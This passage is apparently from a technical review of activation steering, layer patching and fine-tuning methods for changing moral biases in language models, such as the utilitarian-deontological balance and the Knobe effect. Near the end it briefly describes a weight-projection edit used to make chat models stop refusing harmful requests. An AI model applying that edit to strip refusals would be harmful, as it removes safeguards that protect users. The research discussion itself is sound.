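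Hu's continuations are closer to behaviour because the model writes text. In one, the steered model continued the story of the dropped groceries with "I offered to help her carry them to her car." The story is more caring, but the model may still give the same advice as before to someone who asks whether to leave an important call to help a roommate. One could test this by asking the model the roommate questions with and without the edit, in both directions and with free-text answers, then repeating them with a random vector of the same strength. If the edit really reduced omission bias, the model's choice would depend less on whether helping requires a change, and the random vector would not have the same effect.

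## Can steering set a chosen balance between moral views?

A developer might want a model to reason from consequences half the time and from duties the other half. Simple vector addition can push the model either way, but its strength $\alpha$ can be any number, and no particular value corresponds to an even split. Yu and colleagues scaled the strength to the length of the activations, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for each activation separately. Such scaling helps only a little, because edits of the same relative size can still change the answers by very different amounts.

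*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) offers an explanation. In a model simple enough to analyse mathematically, most words related to the target concept become more probable as the strength grows, up to a peak, and then less probable. The position of the peak depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven language models supported these predictions. A strength chosen on one set of dilemmas may therefore be too weak or too strong for the next.

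### Replacing the strength with percentages

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, let the user choose two weights that add up to 100%, one for utilitarianism (consequences) and one for deontology (duties). The first part of their method, Convergent-Divergent Routing, looks for the places in a model where the two kinds of reasoning separate:

1. For every attention head, they trained one probe on the deontology part of the ETHICS benchmark and another on the utilitarianism part. They kept the heads whose probes predicted the labels well enough.
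2. They then turned to the feed-forward network, the part of each layer that processes every token separately, with thousands of units. They assigned a unit to a theory if its input weights matched the model's output direction for the first token of "utilitarianism" or "deontology" more closely than those of most other units.
3. A layer is a branch point if the two theories share some attention heads there but have different units.
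4. To suppress deontology at a branch point, the program recalculates the units that belong only to deontology as if the shared heads had produced nothing. All other units receive their normal input. The team calls this gating.
5. They ran the model on about 14,000 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, once with each theory suppressed, and recorded the residual stream at the branch points.

From the two sets of recordings they extracted a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $d$ for each layer, using a technique from the analysis of brain waves. If $S_U$ and $S_D$ describe how the activations vary in the utilitarian and the deontological version, then

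$$u = \arg\max_w \frac{w^\top S_U\, w}{w^\top S_D\, w}, \qquad d = \arg\min_w \frac{w^\top S_U\, w}{w^\top S_D\, w},$$

with both scaled to length 1. The technique first subtracts each version's average, so these directions capture differences in spread. The concept vectors in earlier steering studies capture differences between averages.

The branch points are not very specific, since 25 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B qualify under the published settings. A layer needs only to have at least one shared head and two sets of units that are not identical. The cut-off for Llama's units was half a standard deviation above the layer's average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 31% of units would pass that cut-off for any word, and about 30% did pass for each theory. The two sets also overlapped about as much as two random sets would. So the units may have little to do with moral reasoning beyond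 their match with the two words.

Gating alone still had a large effect. The table shows the average probability that the model named utilitarianism when it had to name one of the two theories.

| Model | No edit | Deontology suppressed | Utilitarianism suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi 1.5 6B Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Suppressing deontology in Vicuna was meant to make the model more utilitarian, but it made the model less utilitarian. The edit failed in that direction, though Yuan and colleagues describe the result as a "milder response".

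### Computing the edit

Gating offers only two settings. The second part of the method, Dual Logit Calibration, covers the range between them. It treats the activation's projections on $u$ and $d$ as two scores and converts them into percentages with the formula that language models use to turn scores into token probabilities. The edited activation $h'$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{e^{k\,d \cdot h'}}{e^{k\,u \cdot h'} + e^{k\,d \cdot h'}} = \alpha_D,$$

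where $\alpha_D$ is the chosen weight for deontology, $\alpha_U = 1 - \alpha_D$ is the weight for utilitarianism, and $k$ is a scale factor. With $a = d - u$, this is the same as requiring $k\,(a \cdot h') = \ln(\alpha_D / \alpha_U)$. Many edits would achieve this. The smallest one moves the activation along $a$:

$$h' = h + \frac{\tfrac{1}{k}\ln(\alpha_D/\alpha_U) - a \cdot h}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; a.$$

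For example, let $u$ and $d$ be at right angles, so that $\lVert a \rVert^2 = 2$, and let $k = 1$. If the current projection $a \cdot h$ is $-0.4$, the deontological share is about 40%. For a target of 75%, the ratio of the weights is 3, and the shift is

$$\frac{\ln 3 - (-0.4)}{2} = \frac{1.10 + 0.40}{2} \approx 0.75$$

times $a$. The new projection is $-0.4 + 0.75 \times 2 = 1.10$, which is $\ln 3$, as required. The program repeats this calculation at every branch point for every token it generates.

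The user no longer has to guess a strength, but the percentage still depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, a target of 75% would require a projection of 0.55 instead of 1.10. The formula guarantees only the ratio between two projections inside the model, so the team had to test whether 75% there produces 75% in the answers.

With equal weights, the logarithm is zero, so the edit removes the projection along $a$. For any weights, the edit gives every dilemma the same projection along $a$. If the model used this direction to treat a broken promise as a matter of duty and a donation as a matter of welfare, the edit would erase that difference.

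### How close the answers came to the target

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 495 Reddit dilemmas. The model had to give a verdict and then one sentence beginning "From a", followed by the name of a theory. After "From a", they compared the probabilities of the first tokens of the two names:

$$U = \frac{p(\text{utilitarianism})}{p(\text{utilitarianism}) + p(\text{deontology})}.$$

They set eleven targets from 0% to 100% and, for each target, averaged $U$ over the dilemmas. The next table gives the average distance from the target in percentage points.

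| Method | Llama | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Dual Logit Calibration at all branch points | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Calibrated edit at the best single layer, with directions from prompts | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Calibrated edit to the most predictive attention heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |

The method's error for Yi was 8.6 points. The method needed an extra step for Vicuna, because the calibrated edit alone could not distinguish targets above 50% from those below. The program first gated whichever theory had the lower weight and then applied the edit.

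The comparison is unfair to prompting because following the prompt's instructions counts as poor calibration. Besides giving the percentages, the prompt told the model to "Break close cases in favor of the higher-weight framework", so a model that follows it should switch theories near 50%. Llama did, naming utilitarianism about 10% of the time when its weight was 40% and about 76% of the time when its weight was 60%.

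An accurate average can also come from very uneven answers. With a target of 20% utilitarian, Llama's average was 17%, but its median was near zero. It gave almost purely deontological answers to most dilemmas and strongly utilitarian answers to a few, so the balance was mostly across dilemmas rather than within each answer. On DailyDilemmas, lowering Llama's target from 50% to 40% cut the measured share from 54% to 23%.

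The models' scores on school mathematics, trivia and French–English translation mostly held steady after the edit, but they fell noticeably in Vicuna and Yi when the weight on utilitarianism approached zero. With the edit, Llama took about 50% longer to generate each token.

All three models are small and come from 2023 and 2024, and Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Many newer models, including Llama 3.1, let several attention heads share part of their computation. Yuan and colleagues leave adapting their method to such models for later work.

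### Does the named theory describe the reasoning?

The method selects units by how well they match the words "utilitarianism" and "deontology", and the test measures the probability of those same words. An edit could therefore score well on the test by making one word more likely, without changing how the model reasons.

Yuan and colleagues showed people 100 answers from Llama and 100 from Vicuna and asked whether the reason in each answer fitted the theory it named. The reason fitted in 81% of Llama's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. If every mismatched reason belonged to the other theory, a setting that produced 75% deontological labels in Llama would produce only about 66% deontological reasons. That gap of about 9 points is much larger than the 2.2-point error in the table.

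The second check avoided the names and asked Llama to choose between option A, never to violate rights or duties, and option B, to maximise welfare. With targets of 80%, 50% and 20% utilitarian, it chose B 88%, 47% and 13% of the time. This is better evidence that the edit affects more than two words. But the check asked one abstract question 495 times, and A always stood for duty, so a preference for one letter could have contributed to the result.

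Another problem is that the model names a theory only after giving its verdict. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) asked models whom to save in 640 versions of the trolley problem. Reasoning written before the decision was mostly deontological, while explanations written afterwards were mostly consequentialist. The same model could therefore look balanced or one-sided depending on whether it gives its reasons before or after its verdict. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the verdicts changed, which matters more to a user than the theory the model names.

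A single label also leaves out much of the moral reasoning in a longer answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that models switched ethical frameworks between more than half of consecutive reasoning steps.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) used a stricter measure. In each of three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Xu and Sun built one vector for Kantian deontology and one for utilitarianism. A larger model scored every free-text answer for how far it applied each theory, giving no credit for naming a theory. Asking for a theory in the prompt raised its score and lowered the other's. The vectors instead moved both scores in the same direction by nearly the same amount, and some pairs of vectors produced word-for-word identical answers.

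The part that separates the two vectors accounted for only 5% to 8% of each one's squared length. The shared part closely resembled the effect of asking the model to apply some ethical theory without naming one. That is consistent with the shared endorsement subspace reported in *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*

Yuan's method uses the difference between two directions, so it avoids the worst of this problem. But when Xu and Sun steered along a line between the theories, they got only about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, which was no more than a random direction produced. Stronger edits reached a quarter to four tenths of the prompting result before the answers deteriorated. Xu and Sun worked mostly at one layer and did not run Yuan's full procedure, which edits many layers and adjusts to each token. Their main experiment also used only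 eight test situations, though 24 more confirmed the central result. Prompting is therefore the better starting point for a developer who wants one theory or the other. For a setting in between, calibrated steering gave better results, but only for the label.

### Changing one value and leaving the others alone

A company may want to strengthen one value, such as confidentiality, without weakening others, such as innovation. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 organisational values and workplace scenarios that each involve several of them. It first derived a vector for each value by comparing answers that followed all of a scenario's values with answers that violated all of them. The vectors for different values were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, because they all captured compliance in general.

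Value-Isolating Activation Steering, or VIAS, instead compares a model's two answers to the same scenario, one given with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and the other with a prompt that leaves one out. The team kept a pair only if a second model judged that the first answer followed the omitted value, the second didn't, and both followed at least half of the others. Between 13% and 27% of the pairs passed. The average overlap between vectors, ignoring sign, fell to about 0.1 in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and to 0.45 in Phi-3.5 mini.

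To test whether each vector controlled its own value, the team divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the change in the others. Useful control would score well above 1. The scores were -0.53 for Qwen, -0.14 for Mistral and 0.45 for Phi. In Qwen and Mistral, steering towards a value made the model follow it less often on average. Low overlap between vectors evidently isn't enough for separate control, because later layers can combine separate directions in ways their angles don't show. The answer pairs also isolated each value only partly, since up to half of the other values could fail in either answer.

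VIAS did better at raising compliance overall. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the model followed every relevant value.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8% | 63.9% | 61.6% |
| Values listed in the prompt | 67.4% | 72.1% | 60.5% |
| VIAS | 62.4% | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| VIAS and prompt | 69.6% | 75.2% | 72.6% |

The gain over the prompt alone was statistically significant only for Phi. The program added the same combined vector in every scenario, so these figures don't show whether steering can set a chosen balance. Versions that used only the vectors for the values at stake did no better. The problem of units also recurred, because the best strength for Qwen rose from 4 to 24 once the prompt listed the values.

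### Adjusting how much context matters

Instead of fixing the weight of a theory, one can try to change how strongly a model reacts to particular facts. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas in which a person could break a moral rule and added one of three kinds of detail. They spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, described somebody's suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. The sensitivity to a detail is

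$$P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{detail}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{no detail}).$$

Nearly all of the 22 models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but relationships had the largest effect on people, while consequences had the largest effect on most models.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the team computed a vector for each kind of detail by subtracting the activations without it from those with it, giving more weight to dilemmas where the detail changed the answer. They then added the vector at strengths from -5 to 5 and fitted a straight line to the results.

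| Added detail | Shift in people | Fitted shift in Llama, no steering | Change per unit of strength | Strength that cancels the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8.3 points | 8.9 points | 2.2 points | -4.0 |
| Suffering | 10.5 points | 2.4 points | 2.6 points | -0.9 |
| Relationship | 12.2 points | 5.8 points | 1.7 points | -3.4 |

The last column follows from the two before it. So measuring the model's response to steering first is another way to interpret the steering strength, at least for one model and one kind of dilemma. The human figures come from a different selection of dilemmas, so they are only a rough target.

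However, the vectors probably do not change sensitivity. The results in the table come from steering only the version with the added detail and comparing it with the unsteered original. When the team steered the original instead, willingness to break the rule rose by 2.5, 2.8 and 2.0 points per unit, almost the same as for the version with the added detail. Steering both versions would therefore leave the gap between them nearly unchanged. A model in use receives only one version of a story, and the program cannot determine whether it is the original. In practice, a negative strength would probably make the model stricter about rules in general, including for people whose situation has no special features.

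The reported drop in other abilities averaged 1 to 3 percentage points, but at a strength of -5, the vector for suffering lowered accuracy on the common-sense part of ETHICS from 71% to 59%. The average changed little, partly because the model scored about 50%, the level expected from guessing, on two other parts at every strength.

### Is an even balance less biased?

Without any edit, Llama 2 leaned about 62% towards utilitarianism. Moving it to 50% corrects a bias only if 50% is the right reference, and the dilemmas don't establish that it is. The midpoint depends on which theories the scale compares. Yuan and colleagues also balanced utilitarianism against justice, and a model in the middle of that scale may not be in the middle of the first. Neither scale includes character or care within a relationship.

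For many questions, the proportion also matters less than how the model decides between the theories. As Xu and Sun point out, a Kantian and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats the friend merely as a means and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. When the theories agree like this, a different balance changes only the stated reason. When a lie would save a life, they disagree and the model has to choose one. If a 50% setting led it to side with each theory in half of such cases, two people with the same problem could get opposite advice. Somebody who takes both theories seriously would instead ask how much harm the lie prevents and how serious the deception is, and would accept whatever overall proportion results.

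Using people's answers as the reference raises a similar difficulty. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgement as an ideal target, partly because people in their survey were more willing to break rules for relatives than for strangers. They suggest that a legal system might need to ignore family ties while a personal assistant might need to respect them. A developer can defend ignoring them in a legal system on the principle that a court should treat both parties alike, but that would be hard to defend in a model that advises someone on whether to move home to look after a parent.

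## Can the pretrained version of a model undo a bias added by fine-tuning?

Developers of open-weight models often publish the pretrained version alongside the fine-tuned one. If a bias appears only in the fine-tuned version, the pretrained one seems to offer a standard for correcting it. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tried this with a bias in judgements about intention. Copying activations from pretrained models into fine-tuned ones almost eliminated the bias, but it also undid a good deal of other fine-tuning.

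### The chairman and the environment

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit, and the programme goes ahead. Of those who read this story, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The second story replaced "harm" with "help", and only 23% of its readers said that he helped the environment intentionally. This asymmetry is called the Knobe effect.

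The effect also appeared in a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved them into the line of fire, 77% of people called that outcome intentional, compared with 30% when it moved them out. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful agents 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 out of 6 for praise. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe the effect as robust across many later studies, languages and groups of participants.

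Philosophers disagree about whether it is a mistake to call the harm intentional. On one view, people misapply a concept that is purely about states of mind, perhaps because they want to blame the chairman. *The Dual Process model* takes this view and calls the judgement about harm "not logical" because the chairman never intended the harm. Frank Hindriks argues instead that the ordinary concept of intention is partly moral. On his account, people are right to call the harm intentional because the chairman knew about it and went ahead, which gives him a guilty mind in roughly the legal sense.

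Others think that the concept of intentional action is purely descriptive, and that people apply it correctly to two stories that differ in more than one word. *Moral judgment as information processing* explains that we expect people to prevent harm, so someone who is indifferent to a harm seems to welcome it more than someone who is indifferent to a benefit seems to welcome the benefit. When researchers made the two attitudes equal, people judged the side effects equally intentional. When people could describe the action in other ways, they rarely chose "intentionally" and instead said that the chairman acted knowingly, as often for harm as for help.

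The effect may have different causes for harmful and helpful side effects. Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, found that stronger negative emotions went with higher ratings of intention for harmful side effects but not for helpful ones, where ratings depended on how common people thought such behaviour was.

A corrected model should show no gap between harm and help if the effect is a mistake. But the effect may be part of what "intentionally" means, in which case a model without the gap would use the word incorrectly.

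### The gap before and after fine-tuning

Raimondi and colleagues took 80 scenarios from Ngo's study, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused their deaths intentionally. The team collected 283 answers per scenario from each model, with varying amounts of randomness, and computed

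$$\Delta = \operatorname{avg}(\text{rating for harm}) - \operatorname{avg}(\text{rating for help}).$$

| Model | Pretrained: harm / help | Gap | Fine-tuned: harm / help | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | -0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | -0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
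| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap grew in all six models. It also grew with model size in the Gemma family, but not in the two Llama models.

In an earlier study, 22 people rated 20 of the same scenarios, and their gap was 3.15. Only the two larger Gemma models clearly have a larger gap than people, although the team writes that models often amplify human biases. Llama and Mistral have about half the human gap, so reducing theirs to zero makes them less like people.

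The number 283 matches the number of participants in Ngo's first experiment, but those people rated only 15 of the 40 pairs of stories, on a different scale. The team also treats repeated answers from one model as separate participants in its statistical tests, which they aren't. The tests show that a model's ratings differ reliably on these 80 scenarios, but not how far the result extends to new ones.

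Random answers could explain the small gaps in the pretrained models, just as they could explain the base Llama model's lack of omission bias. Numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 would average 5 for both kinds of story, leaving no gap, and three of the six pretrained models have averages within 0.75 of 5. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also found less bias in pretrained models than in their tuned versions, but one of the pretrained models, Gemma 3 27B, gave usable answers to only 19 of 120 items.

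### How layer patching works

To remove the gap, Raimondi and colleagues used layer patching. For each layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, they did the following:

1. They ran the pretrained model on a scenario and recorded its residual stream after layer $\ell$.
2. They put this in place of the fine-tuned model's residual stream at the same layer.
3. They let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation and give a rating.
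4. They repeated this for all 80 scenarios and computed the gap.

If $P$ is the pretrained model and $F$ the fine-tuned one, the answer to scenario $x$ is

$$F_{\ell+1:L}\big(P_{1:\ell}(x)\big).$$

At the best layer, patching reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. The team calls the method a "surgical intervention" because the patched models also did almost as well as before on tests of general ability.

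Replacing the activations at a single layer $\ell$ removes the effect of all fine-tuning up to that layer, because the residual stream carries everything that the earlier layers pass on. The result is the same as running a model built from the first $\ell$ layers of the pretrained version and the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one. For their tests of general ability, the team patched Llama at layer 11 of 32, Mistral at layer 15 of 32 and Gemma at layer 19 of 42. This discards the tuning in about a third of Llama's layers and almost half of the others'.

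This also weakens the claim that the bias is in the middle and late layers. The team inferred the location from the average activations for harmful and helpful stories, which differed most in those layers of the tuned models. But activations should differ between a story about killing babies and one about a benefit, whether or not the model is biased. The patch at layer 11 leaves Llama's 21 later layers fully tuned, yet the team reports a low gap with that patch. Those later layers evidently don't produce the effect when they receive only pretrained activations.

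A narrower test would keep the fine-tuned model everywhere except in one layer, and give only that layer its pretrained weights:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + g_\ell^{\text{pretrained}}(h_\ell).$$

If a single layer were responsible for the bias, this should remove it.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) uses another comparison that would help. It measures the effect of swapping in tuned late layers twice, once after pretrained early layers and once after tuned ones. For the Knobe effect in Llama 3.1 8B, this requires four gaps, and Raimondi's study supplies three:

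| | Pretrained later layers | Fine-tuned later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained earlier layers | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned earlier layers | not reported | 1.60 |

If the missing gap were about 1.6, tuning the earlier layers would be enough to create the effect. If it were close to 0.24, both parts would need tuning to create it.

### Does a gap of zero mean that the model judges better?

The patched models' gaps are smaller than those of the pretrained models that supplied the activations. Gemma's gap fell to 0.03, although its pretrained version has a gap of 0.51, so the patch didn't simply restore the earlier judgements. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result from swapping activations between a base model and a fine-tuned one in a test with textbook summaries. The base model scored -0.48 with the tuned model's activations inserted at layer 12, far below the tuned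 model's own score of -0.04. A patched model can behave differently from both of the models it combines, because its later layers weren't trained on the activations they receive.

Raimondi and colleagues also chose the layer in a way that favours a small gap. They tried every layer on the 80 scenarios and reported the smallest gap from those same scenarios. With 32 or 42 layers to choose from, some of the reduction may be luck. They could have chosen the layer on half of the pairs and tested it on the other half.

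Even a gap that stayed at zero on new stories could have a bad explanation. Suppose that a fine-tuned model gives these ratings, and that two different patches change them as follows:

| Case | Fine-tuned | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that the agent aimed at | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Harm as a foreseen side effect | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Help as a foreseen side effect | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Accident | 1 | 1 | 6 |

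Both patches reduce the Knobe gap from 2 to 0. Patch A corrects the asymmetry and keeps the difference between a deliberate act and an accident, while patch B destroys the model's ability to judge intention. The 80 scenarios contain only side effects, so testing on them can't distinguish the two patches. The study also reports only the gap after patching, not the average ratings for harm and help, so Llama and Mistral may have reached exactly 0.00 by giving every story the same rating. Adding deliberate harms and accidents to the test would take little work and would show whether the patched models can still judge intention.

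### What the patch costs

Raimondi and colleagues report "only minor regressions around 1%" on four standard benchmarks. The average losses support this, at 1.1 percentage points for Llama, 0.2 for Mistral and 1.5 for Gemma. Scores changed more on two of the benchmarks, MMLU, which the steering studies also used, and TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt people to repeat common misconceptions.

| Model and benchmark | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Patched |
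|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 45.1% | 54.1% | 53.4% |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 59.5% | 53.4% | 59.3% |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 42.6% | 55.9% | 46.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MMLU | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulQA | 45.4% | 60.2% | 55.4% |

Mistral lost 9.8 points on TruthfulQA, but its average hardly changed because it gained 5.9 points on MMLU and 3.3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. All three changes brought the model closer to its pretrained version. Fine-tuning had raised Mistral's TruthfulQA score by 13.3 points, and the patch removed about three quarters of that gain. Llama lost about four fifths of its MMLU gain from fine-tuning. These results would be expected if the patch undoes fine-tuning in general, including the Knobe effect.

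The team also chose the layers for these benchmarks because they were central and had a low gap, but did not report their exact gap. The near-zero gaps and the small average losses may therefore come from different patches.

None of the four benchmarks tests what developers mainly fine-tune for, such as following instructions, holding a conversation or refusing dangerous requests. *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which also swaps single layers' activations between a base and a tuned model, uses a more suitable measure. For a prompt $x$ with an answer $y^+$ that people preferred and an answer $y^-$ that they rejected, it computes

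$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

If this difference shrank after a Knobe patch, the patch would have removed some of the model's preference for good answers along with the bias.

### Which biases does fine-tuning introduce?

Raimondi's comparison supports the view that the Knobe effect becomes visible through fine-tuning. Other biases behave similarly. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that pretrained models almost never changed an answer to follow a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user, but their tuned versions often did.

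But fine-tuning may reveal a tendency that pretraining has already shaped. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the 12 resulting models. The models grouped mainly by their pretrained version, whereas they would have grouped by dataset if the tuning data determined the biases.

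Pretraining can influence a bias that barely shows in the pretrained model's scores. One example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, both pretrained models scored close to zero (0.04 for OLMo and -0.03 for T5). After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored -0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped their fine-tuning datasets, most of the resulting models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained version.

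The grouping was weak, though. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, sorting the models by pretrained version scored 0.104 and sorting them by tuning data scored 0.028. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the pretraining text may not be the only cause of the difference. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. None of these experiments measured the Knobe effect. A direct test would tune one pretrained model on several datasets and compare the gaps.

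*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* gives evidence that base models already separate moral foundations. This seems to conflict with Raimondi's finding that the average activations for harmful and helpful stories hardly differed at any layer of the pretrained models. However, Raimondi's team compared the raw size of the differences. Suppose the two kinds of story differ by only 0.1 on average along some direction, but every story lies within 0.02 of its group's average. A probe could then separate them perfectly, even though a chart scaled to the much larger differences in a tuned model would show almost nothing.

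A pretrained model can therefore represent that a side effect is harmful without this affecting its rating of intention. Raimondi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that fine-tuning rewards consistent judgements and so amplifies asymmetries that were latent after pretraining. However, the change can't lie only in how the later layers use the activations, because the tuned later layers should then have produced a gap from pretrained activations too, unless they can't process those activations properly.

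A bias that first appears in a chatbot during fine-tuning may also come from the pretraining of another model. Developers often train another pretrained model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to tune the chatbot. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favoured words related to communion, or closeness to others. More preference data narrowed the difference, but in one type of reward model it remained large after more than 630,000 comparisons.

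Going back to the pretrained version wouldn't help with some faults. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compared what OLMo 3 judges to be right with what it chooses when it has to act, and found a discrepancy both before and after fine-tuning. In the tuned model, the discrepancy was 5.5 percentage points with nothing at stake and 8.4 under pressure. The paper treats the base model's figure with caution because the required answer format may not suit that model.

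### Finding the right pretrained version

Layer patching requires the weights of both the pretrained and fine-tuned models, so outsiders can't use it to correct a closed model. Raimondi and colleagues say future work should prioritize methods that don't need the pretrained model.

Even a published base model may not be the one that fine-tuning started from. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the weights of several OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. The study used the checkpoint it identified as the starting point for fine-tuning, because the main base checkpoint had almost no similarity to it. A patch from an unrelated checkpoint could remove a bias simply by feeding the later layers activations that they can't use.

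The label "pretrained" also doesn't guarantee that a model is unaffected by tuning. Qwen's was the only base model in the study that followed the misleading cues. Its developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, which may explain the result, though the study couldn't test this.

*Weight Patching* (2026) describes a way to find which parts of a model a behaviour comes from by transferring weights instead of activations. This also requires both the pretrained and fine-tuned versions. But if the Knobe effect came from a small set of weights, a developer could restore those to their pretrained values and keep the rest of the fine-tuning.

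Researchers without the pretrained weights can still test whether the bias depends on the word "intentionally". When people could choose "knowingly", most did so for both the harmful and the helpful chairman. If a tuned model does the same, the difference between its judgments of the two chairmen may come largely from a question that offers no suitable answer. Changing the question would then be safer than replacing a third of the model.

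## Can further training on new data change a model's norms?

Unlike layer patching, further training requires only a model's own weights and some examples, and a few examples can be enough. In 2021, two researchers changed how GPT-3 answered questions on sensitive topics by training it on 80 written answers. Deciding what the examples should contain is harder, because whoever writes or labels them chooses the norms the model will learn.

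### How a small dataset changes a large model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions $x$ with good answers $y$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Further training on examples of good answers makes each token of those answers more probable. The computation is the same as in pretraining, but the model can already write many kinds of answers, so the examples mostly have to make one kind more likely than the others.

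Sometimes people can't write an ideal answer but can tell which of two is better. From such preference pairs, a developer can train a reward model $r$ to score the preferred answer $y^+$ above the rejected answer $y^-$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big).$$

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

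Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A low-rank update, often called LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With a rank of 16, $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, so the developer trains only 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many. The developer can later undo the correction by leaving out $BA$.

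### Editing the weights by arithmetic

Any fine-tuning run changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and a developer can treat the difference as something to add or subtract:

$$\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_0, \qquad \theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda \Delta.$$

In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs to about a sixth of what it had been, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

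Someone who wanted to reduce omission bias could train a copy of the model to recommend inaction every time, then subtract that update. But the copy might mostly learn to write "no". Subtracting the update would then make the model write "yes" more often without changing how it treats inaction. Subtracting a company's tuning from its chat model is even less selective. With $\lambda = 1$, it gives back the pretrained model, removing the biases that fine-tuning introduced along with everything else it taught.

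Another edit makes projection removal permanent. If a matrix $W$ writes to the residual stream, replacing it with

$$W' = (I - v v^\top)\, W$$

stops it from writing anything along the direction $v$. Andy Arditi and colleagues used this edit in 2024 to make chat models stop refusing harmful requests. Like removal from activations, the edit takes out everything else that $v$ carries. Toxicity and refusal are also much easier to recognise than a skewed verdict, so neither success establishes that weight arithmetic can correct a moral judgement.

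### Eighty written answers

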